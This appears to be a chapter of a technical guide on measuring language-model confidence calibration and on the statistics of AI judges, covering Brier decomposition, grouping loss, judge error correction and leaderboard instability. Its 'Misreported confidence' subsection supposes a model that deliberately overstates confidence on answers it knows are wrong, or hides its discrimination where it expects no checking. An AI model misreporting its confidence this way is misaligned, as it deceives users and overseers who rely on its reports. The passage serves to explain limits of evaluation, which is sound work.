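How well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones varies a great deal between tasks. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.876 for one model's confidence in its medical answers, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for the coding agents. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that failures on factual recall are easier to predict than failures on multi-step reasoning. A good AUROC on a quiz therefore doesn't show that the same model's confidence will separate working code from broken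 code.

### What recalibration can fix

A general bias in confidence is easy to correct. If X's owner subtracts 10 points from every stated confidence, X's calibration error disappears and its Brier score improves from 0.215 to 0.205. Y's owner can improve its score from 0.195 to 0.185 by replacing 60% with 70% and 90% with 80%. But Y's resolution is still only 0.0025, because its answers are right about equally often whatever the stated confidence.

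After recalibration, neither model has any answers above 80% confidence. In the review example, every answer would then go to a human, which prevents the £2,500 loss but saves no reviews. Recalibration shows that the confident answers are wrong 20% of the time, but identifying the safe ones among them would require better information.

A coding agent's confidence estimates can have a low calibration error and still distinguish poorly between its successes and failures. Platt scaling reduced GPT-5.2 Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but its AUROC was only 0.58. With an AUROC that low, calibrated estimates have to stay close to the 35% success rate for almost every task, so they would be of little help to someone deciding which changes to review.

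Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate, and checked whether this did more than lower the estimates. For GPT-5.2 Codex, confidence fell by 0.11 on correct changes and 0.12 on faulty ones, so the new prompt only lowered the estimates. For Claude, it fell by 0.08 on correct changes and 0.16 on faulty ones, and for Gemini by 0.05 and 0.18. Larger drops on faulty changes would be expected if these two agents had found real faults. The AUROCs for Claude and Gemini also rose, but neither increase was significant (p = 0.09 and 0.18).

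A correction can add resolution if it uses more than the stated probability. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to adjust forecasts after reading the question. The training data were the outcomes of 7,824 questions, along with human forecasts or market prices for each. On later questions, the adjusted forecasts were generally better calibrated and separated events from non-events better than forecasts adjusted by standard recalibration. The model can raise one 70% forecast and lower another, whereas Platt scaling has to adjust both identically.

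### Grouping loss

Pooling different types of question can hide miscalibration, which is dangerous if the model is overconfident on one type and users skip checks on its answers. Suppose a coding agent gives 200 changes an 80% chance of being correct. Half are routine and half involve several processes running at once:

| | Changes | Stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 100 | 80% | 95% |
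| Several processes | 100 | 80% | 65% |
| All | 200 | 80% | 80% |

The calibration error and the signed gap are both zero, and a recalibration regression would leave the forecasts unchanged. But a team that skips review at 80% confidence would accept 35 faulty changes among the 100 changes that involve several processes, instead of the 20 it expects.

Statisticians call the cost of treating such cases alike the grouping loss. If p is the forecast, c is the outcome rate among all questions with that forecast and q is the true probability for a particular question, the expected Brier score is the average of

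(p − c)² + (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the calibration error, the second is the grouping loss and the third is the uncertainty that would remain if the forecaster knew every true probability. In the example, c is 0.80 and q is 0.95 or 0.65, so the grouping loss is 0.15², or 0.0225. The score falls from 0.16 to 0.1375 if the team forecasts 95% or 65%, depending on the type of change, instead of 80%.

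Nobody can measure the full grouping loss, because true probabilities are unknown. Evaluators can only check the subsets they think of, by calculating the signed gap in each. With 100 changes per group, each gap has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the 15-point gaps here would be clear. Searching dozens of subsets requires a correction for multiple tests, and preferably new data to confirm any findings.

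Calibration is worth checking separately on cases with conflicting information. In the medical study, the model was less confident when information was missing, but not significantly less confident when pieces of information conflicted (p = 0.94). If conflicting information makes errors more common, the model will be overconfident on those cases even when its overall calibration is good.

### Training on scoring rules

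Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities, by rewarding it with a proper score. The five copies in the August 2026 experiment by Turtel and colleagues started from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and learned from 7,076 questions about news events. These are the full results on the 965 test questions, with five forecasts per question:

| Score used in training | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC |
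|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five improvements in Brier score over the original model were significant, four at the 1% level and Beta(8,8) at the 5% level, in a paired bootstrap that kept the five forecasts for each question together. Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.204. The original model beat that score by 0.018, and the model trained on the Brier score beat it by 0.039.

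The rise in AUROC can't be compared directly with the much larger fall in calibration error because the two are on different scales. If the calibration gaps were equally large in every bin, Murphy's calibration error would have fallen by about 0.009 in the Brier-trained copy, less than half of its total gain of 0.021. Uneven gaps could make that share larger. In the researchers' own decomposition, which relies on a statistical model of the forecasts, the Brier-trained copy uses more relevant information and the log-trained copy has less random variation.

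Differences between the trained copies are much less certain. With forecasts on 965 questions spread evenly over ten bins, noise alone would produce an ECE of about 0.03, so 0.043 and 0.057 are hard to tell apart.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applied the same idea to agents. At every step, a small Qwen model output a probability that its attempt would succeed, and the reward depended on how this probability compared with the final result. On simulated household tasks, training reduced the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate.

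Hathidara then checked where the improvement came from. The trained agent could tell from the first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. A user could therefore rely on it to choose which tasks to give to a human, but less so to decide which attempts to stop. Elsewhere in the study, a formula using only the number of steps taken and the length of the output predicted success at least as well as the trained confidence did in two of three environments. Long attempts usually fail, so an agent can appear to foresee failure when it has only learned to track how long the attempt has run.

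The form of the reward hardly affected AUROC. On simulated online shopping, six rewards gave AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.88 with overlapping intervals, compared with 0.56 for training on the task alone. One of the six, the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, encourages exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration can ruin calibration without changing the order of the probabilities, so a good AUROC doesn't show that the probabilities a reward produces are safe to use for setting thresholds.

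### Misreported confidence

None of these measures can show whether a model honestly reports its own estimate. They only compare stated probabilities with outcomes, so an honest mistake gets the same score as a deliberate one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether their models' ratings reflect real self-monitoring. A model could also base its rating on having learned that similar questions are usually easy.

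Selective misreporting would be especially hard to detect. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and is calibrated on 990 of them, but deliberately claims 95% confidence in ten it knows are wrong. Those ten answers raise the signed gap by less than 0.01, which is typically smaller than the gap's standard error in a test of that size. The error rate among the most confident answers would be more informative, but only if the test included the situations in which the model misreports.

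A model could also hide its ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones by reporting its average success rate as its confidence in every answer. Its calibration would be perfect and its resolution zero, as if it lacked that ability. Training on a proper score discourages this on the training questions, where hiding information lowers the reward, but doesn't guarantee that the model won't do it on questions where it has learned that nobody will check the outcome.

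## Comparing AI judges

Most AI judges give a verdict instead of a probability, and a leaderboard based on these verdicts counts how many of each model's answers the judge approved. The significance tests in earlier sections treat every recorded score as correct. If a judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, those tests can find a significant difference between two models that are equally good.

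### Sensitivity, specificity and false gaps

A judge's sensitivity is the share of right answers it approves, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use them to calculate the average share of answers that the judge will approve:

reported accuracy = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

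Suppose models A and B are each right half the time. The judge approves 90% of the right answers from both, but it rejects 80% of A's wrong answers and only 70% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are better written. Out of 1,000 answers from each model:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Wrong answers approved | 100 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
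| Reported accuracy | 55% | 60% |

The judge causes the entire 5-point gap, and adding questions only makes the gap look more certain. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the gap is two standard errors with 400 questions and ten with 10,000.

If the judge's error rates were the same for both models, the ranking would be right but the gap would shrink. The reported gap would equal the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, J is 0.6. A model that is right 50% of the time would then score 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time would score 87%, so a 45-point gap would become 27 points.

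A judge that usually agrees with humans can still report a gap between two models that doesn't exist. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers an evaluator who knows only that the judge is correct on a share r of each model's answers. The ranking of two models is guaranteed only if their true accuracies differ by more than 2(1 − r). If the judge is correct 85% of the time, they must differ by more than 30 points. Guaranteeing the order of two models 2 points apart would take 99% agreement. These are worst cases, but leading models are often only a few points apart.

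### Correcting for known error rates

Solving the formula for true accuracy gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

corrected accuracy = (reported accuracy + specificity − 1) / J

This is (0.55 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 for A and (0.60 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 for B. Both equal 0.5, so the false gap between A and B disappears.

In practice nobody knows the error rates exactly. Lee and colleagues recommend the following procedure:

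1. Have people label a calibration set that includes both right and wrong answers, and run the judge on it.
2. Estimate sensitivity from the right answers and specificity from the wrong ones.
3. Apply the correction to the judge's results on the main test set.
4. Report a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both sets.

The variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

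where r is the reported accuracy on n answers, θ is the corrected accuracy, q₁ is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ right answers, and q₀ is the specificity estimated from m₀ wrong ones. Dividing by J² makes every source of noise larger, and a weak judge makes the estimate almost useless.

With 1,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the correction raises model A's standard error from 1.6 to 4.2 points. Model B's standard error after correction is 5.2 points. The corrected gap between the models is zero, with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 13 points. The correction removes the false gap, but it leaves the estimate too imprecise to detect most real gaps.

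Lee and colleagues found in simulations that intervals based on the raw results almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The corrected intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 points wide. Lee and colleagues suggest narrowing such intervals by first labelling about ten right and ten wrong answers, then using the preliminary error rates to decide which kind needs more labels.

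*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to adjust the pass mark instead of the score. Suppose a model may fail on at most 5% of prompts, and the judge flags 90% of failures but also 10% of acceptable answers. If the model fails on exactly 5%, the judge will flag 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 14%, of its answers, so the equivalent limit on flagged answers is 14%.

### When one correction serves two models

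Human labels are expensive, and measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for new models reduces the number needed. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the new model is right more or less often, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new model's answers. In the example, the judge's error rates differ between A and B. Applying A's error rates to B's result gives (0.60 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7, or 57%, and the false gap grows from 5 points to 7.

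Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with a known answer key. The judge, Mistral Large, read the reasoning of two small models without their final answers and decided whether it led to the right one. It approved 99% of the correct responses from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 75% of those from Gemma 3 12B. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points:

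| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 4.8 | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction increased the error from 17.5 points to 37.8. Separate corrections avoided a confident wrong conclusion, but J for Gemma's answers was only 0.09, and dividing by such a small number produced an interval more than 100 points wide.

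Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's approval rate on a large set of answers and, instead of dividing by J, adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on a small labelled sample from the same model. A refined version, which Fiedler used, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are poor predictors of the truth. Here it got the direction of the difference right but overstated the lead, and its interval missed the true value.

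Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with an interval for the difference in J. In biology that interval excluded zero, which was a clear warning against using a shared correction. On mathematics questions it included zero, yet the shared correction still turned Gemma's true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. When two models are close, an interval for the difference in J that includes zero is therefore not enough to justify a shared correction.

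### How many human labels a judge saves

An evaluator with 200 human labels could ignore the judge and calculate the model's accuracy on those 200 answers. For model A, the standard error would be 3.5 points, compared with 4.2 for the Rogan-Gladen correction. Even with unlimited judged answers, the correction's standard error would fall only to 3.6. Lee and colleagues derive when a corrected judge beats human labels alone. If the model is right half the time, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 0.854. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

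Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the labels, because it also counts the accuracy they show directly. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than its optimally weighted version when the labelled answers are a random sample and verdicts are yes or no. The judge multiplies the effective number of labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For model A, ρ² is 0.495, so 200 labels can do the work of 396 and the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

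Their main result concerns a judge whose verdicts are correct no more often than the answers of the model it grades. If such a judge is correct at least half the time, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The reduction is usually much smaller. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.58. The judge is correct on 85% of the answers, but ρ² is only 0.14, so the judge reduces the number of labels needed by 14%.

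In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part chatbot prompts, the gain mostly stayed below the factor of two, even with judges somewhat stronger than the graded models. It exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

The limit is higher when checking an answer is easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the work by a factor of up to four instead of two. Judges can therefore save more work on tasks such as comparing an answer with a reference solution than on questions that neither model can reliably answer.

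### McNemar's test for two judges

Suppose judges C and D grade the same 400 answers, which people have also labelled:

| | D correct | D wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C correct | 300 | 40 | 340 |
| C wrong | 22 | 38 | 60 |
| Total | 322 | 78 | 400 |

C is correct on 85% of the answers and D on 80.5%. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the 62 answers on which exactly one judge is correct. If the judges were equally accurate, each would be expected to win about half of these. The test statistic is

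(40 − 22)² / (40 + 22) = 5.2

which exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84 and gives a p-value of 0.02. Treating the two accuracies as separate samples would give 0.09. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, an exact calculation based on coin flips is safer.

The result shows that C is more accurate on this mix of answers. Running the test separately on the 300 right answers and the 100 wrong ones shows where the advantage comes from:

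| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| C correct | 94% | 58% |
| D correct | 84% | 70% |
| Only C correct | 36 | 4 |
| Only D correct | 6 | 16 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.01 |

C has higher sensitivity and D has higher specificity, and both differences are statistically significant. C's overall lead depends on the proportion of answers that are right, which is three-quarters here.

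### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the human labels. It equals the share of answers that are right times the judge's sensitivity, plus the share that are wrong times its specificity. It therefore changes with the proportion of right answers, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Cohen's kappa tries to allow for agreement by chance:

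kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the verdicts and labels would match if the judge approved the same share of answers at random. When 95% of the answers are right, a judge that approves everything has 95% agreement but a kappa of zero. Kappa corrects that flaw but still depends on the mix. Here are the same two judges with different shares of right answers:

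| Share of right answers | C's agreement | D's agreement | C's kappa | D's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% | 74% | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 76% | 77% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 75% | 85% | 81% | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 92% | 83% | 0.39 | 0.23 |

Both measures favour D when half or fewer of the answers are right, and C when more than half are. A judge chosen for its performance on a strong model's answers may therefore be the wrong choice for judging a weak model's answers, and kappas from datasets with different shares of right answers are not comparable.

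*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for choosing judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity, or equivalently by Youden's J, because neither measure depends on the mix of good and bad answers. D scores slightly higher, with a J of 0.54 against 0.52. Either measure suits someone who considers both kinds of error equally harmful. In a safety check, specificity deserves more weight if approving a dangerous answer is far worse than rejecting a harmless one, as it may be.

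### Ability and leniency

C approves more answers than D, both right and wrong. Signal detection theory separates this leniency from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Engineers and psychologists developed the theory in the 1950s to study tasks such as reading radar screens.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of quality, and that the judge approves if the impression exceeds a threshold. Impressions of right and wrong answers follow two overlapping normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between their centres, d′ ("d-prime"), measures ability. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres, called the criterion, measures leniency:

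d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

criterion = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A negative criterion means the judge leans towards approval.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| Criterion | −0.68 | −0.24 |

The 0.44 difference in the criterion is about five standard errors, so C is clearly more lenient. The difference in d′ is only 1.4 standard errors, so we can't conclude from the 400 answers that either judge has more ability. If the estimates were exact, moving C's threshold to the midpoint would make its sensitivity and specificity both 0.81 and raise its J from 0.52 to 0.62, well above D's. J measures a judge at its present threshold, while d′ estimates what it could do at any threshold. That estimate assumes normal distributions, which we can't check with a single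 pair of error rates. If the judge gives graded ratings, the AUROC measures ability without this assumption.

A judge's leniency can depend on the examples in its prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples with 75% approvals made a judge approve more answers without improving its agreement with people. Examples with 25% approvals produced no matching shift towards rejection, although this finding rests on a single set of examples for each dataset. The judge's agreement with people was low throughout, with kappas of 0.17 to 0.36, compared with 0.69 between the human annotators.

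### Judges that state probabilities

When a judge gives a probability that each answer is right, the Brier decomposition makes a similar distinction. Resolution measures how well the judge separates right from wrong answers, and leniency shows up in the calibration error.

Suppose a judge gives each of 100 answers a 0.9 probability of being right, and 75 are right. It gives each of another 100 a probability of 0.5, and 25 are right. Its calibration error is 0.0425, its resolution is 0.0625 and its Brier score is 0.23. The stated probabilities are too high by 0.15 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. The calibration error equals the square of the average gap, 0.20² = 0.04, plus the variance of the gaps, 0.0025. Nearly all of this judge's miscalibration is therefore general leniency. Full recalibration would lower the Brier score to 0.1875, and subtracting 0.20 from every probability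 would lower it to 0.19.

The reviewing agents in the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues were judges of this kind, and they were lenient. Gemini 3 Pro overestimated the success rate by 55 percentage points, which alone adds 0.30 to its Brier score. A judge that gave every change a 22% chance of success, the actual rate, would have scored 0.17.

Evaluators who use a judge to compare models should calculate the components separately for each model's answers, because pooling models can mislead in the same ways as pooling question types. A judge that overrates one model by 0.1 and underrates another by 0.1 can look perfectly calibrated overall, even though its estimate of the gap between them is off by 0.2.

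### Replacing human annotators

Many tasks have no answer key. For example, people disagree about which of two replies is more helpful, so the closest thing to a correct label is the majority opinion. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator on such tasks. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

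1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, check whether the model or the left-out annotator agrees with more of the remaining annotators.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance.
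5. Repeat this for every annotator and apply the version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that is valid under any dependence. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The allowance reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

Suppose that on 100 items the model agrees better with the other annotators on 20, the left-out annotator does on 25, and they tie on 55. Ties count for both, so the shares are 0.75 for the model and 0.80 for the annotator. With an allowance of 0.2, the model wins with a p-value of 0.014. If the results were the same for all three annotators, the model would pass even though each annotator agreed better with the others more often than the model did. With an allowance of 0.1, the p-value is 0.23 and the model fails. Passing therefore means that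 the model is not worse than an annotator by more than the allowance.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting, but success varied even within a dataset. For example, models rating images of skin lesions passed when rating colour but struggled with shape. No model won against any expert on MT-Bench, which involves comparing two chatbots' conversations. Yet GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of those items, while pairs of experts agreed with each other on 66%. Each expert had labelled only about 82 items, and most items had just two labels, so the failure is weak evidence that the models were worse.

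The test requires the same annotators to label all the items, which large projects rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement by resampling the items and drawing a small panel of human labels for each one. It then replaces one label in each panel with the model's and measures how much agreement within the panels falls. By default, a model passes if the data show that disagreement rises by less than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, disagreement is 0.4 and must stay below 0.44, so agreement must stay above 0.56.

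Of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 71 passed with a standard prompt and 95 passed with the best of five prompting methods for each judge. Choosing the best method probably inflates the second figure somewhat (the winner's curse). Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task, so passing on one task is weak evidence that the judge will pass on another.

Both tests measure agreement with people, so a judge that makes the same mistakes as people can pass. Neither test checks whether the judge treats every graded model alike. A judge could pass both tests on a mixed set of answers and still create the false 5-point gap between A and B.

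### Repeated runs of the same judge

Judge verdicts also change from run to run. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how much this affects leaderboards. Four judges compared the answers of ten models with those of a fixed reference model, using 500 prompts from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only Arena-Hard.) Ayyagari ran each judge ten times at temperature 0, with the same answers and the same version of the judge.

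When Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, repeated a comparison, two runs gave different verdicts about 5% of the time. All of these disagreements came from the roughly 13% of comparisons whose verdicts changed at least once, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts differed between runs 0.13% of the time on Arena-Hard, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's differed almost 10% of the time on AlpacaEval.

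These changes largely cancelled in the averages. With Gemini as the judge, the same models made up the top one, top three and top five in all ten runs. But a stable order on one set of prompts doesn't show that the order would hold on another. Ayyagari resampled the prompts, the runs or both, and counted how many of the nine pairs of neighbouring models kept their order in fewer than 95% of the resamples:

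| Benchmark and judge | Prompts only | Runs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

For the main judge, 4 to 6 of the 9 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were unresolved. Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts, so even a perfectly consistent judge would leave nearly as many pairs unresolved. Adding prompts therefore helps much more than running the judge again. The counts also depend on which ten models are compared, and models that differed more in quality would leave fewer pairs unresolved.

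More runs or prompts would not remove systematic disagreements between judges. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked about 13 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders, although they read the same answers. Ayyagari also chose 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in every run of the main judge, but only eight held in every run of every judge.

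### Judges and their own answers

One of the disputed orderings may reflect self-preference, judges' tendency to favour their own answers. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen first. Ayyagari points out that a length limit cut off some answers, and the judges may instead have disagreed because they penalized this differently. A single pair of models is also weak evidence for a general tendency.

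Testing whether a judge is biased towards its own answers requires human labels or an answer key, because it may approve them more often simply because they are better. The test compares the judge's sensitivity and specificity on its own answers with those on other models' answers of the same kind. A judge that favours itself would approve a larger share of its own wrong answers, reject a smaller share of its own right ones, or both.

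Fiedler's biology data allow a similar check for models from the same family. Google's Gemma 4 31B, the study's other judge, approved 57% of the wrong responses from the older Gemma 3 and 45% of those from Qwen, a difference that was not significant. But it approved only 75% of Gemma 3's right responses, compared with 98% of Qwen's. Overall, it scored Gemma 3 11.5 points below Qwen, although Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points ahead. Mistral Large, which belongs to neither family, made a similar error, so the cause is probably how Gemma 3 wrote its answers and not the shared family.
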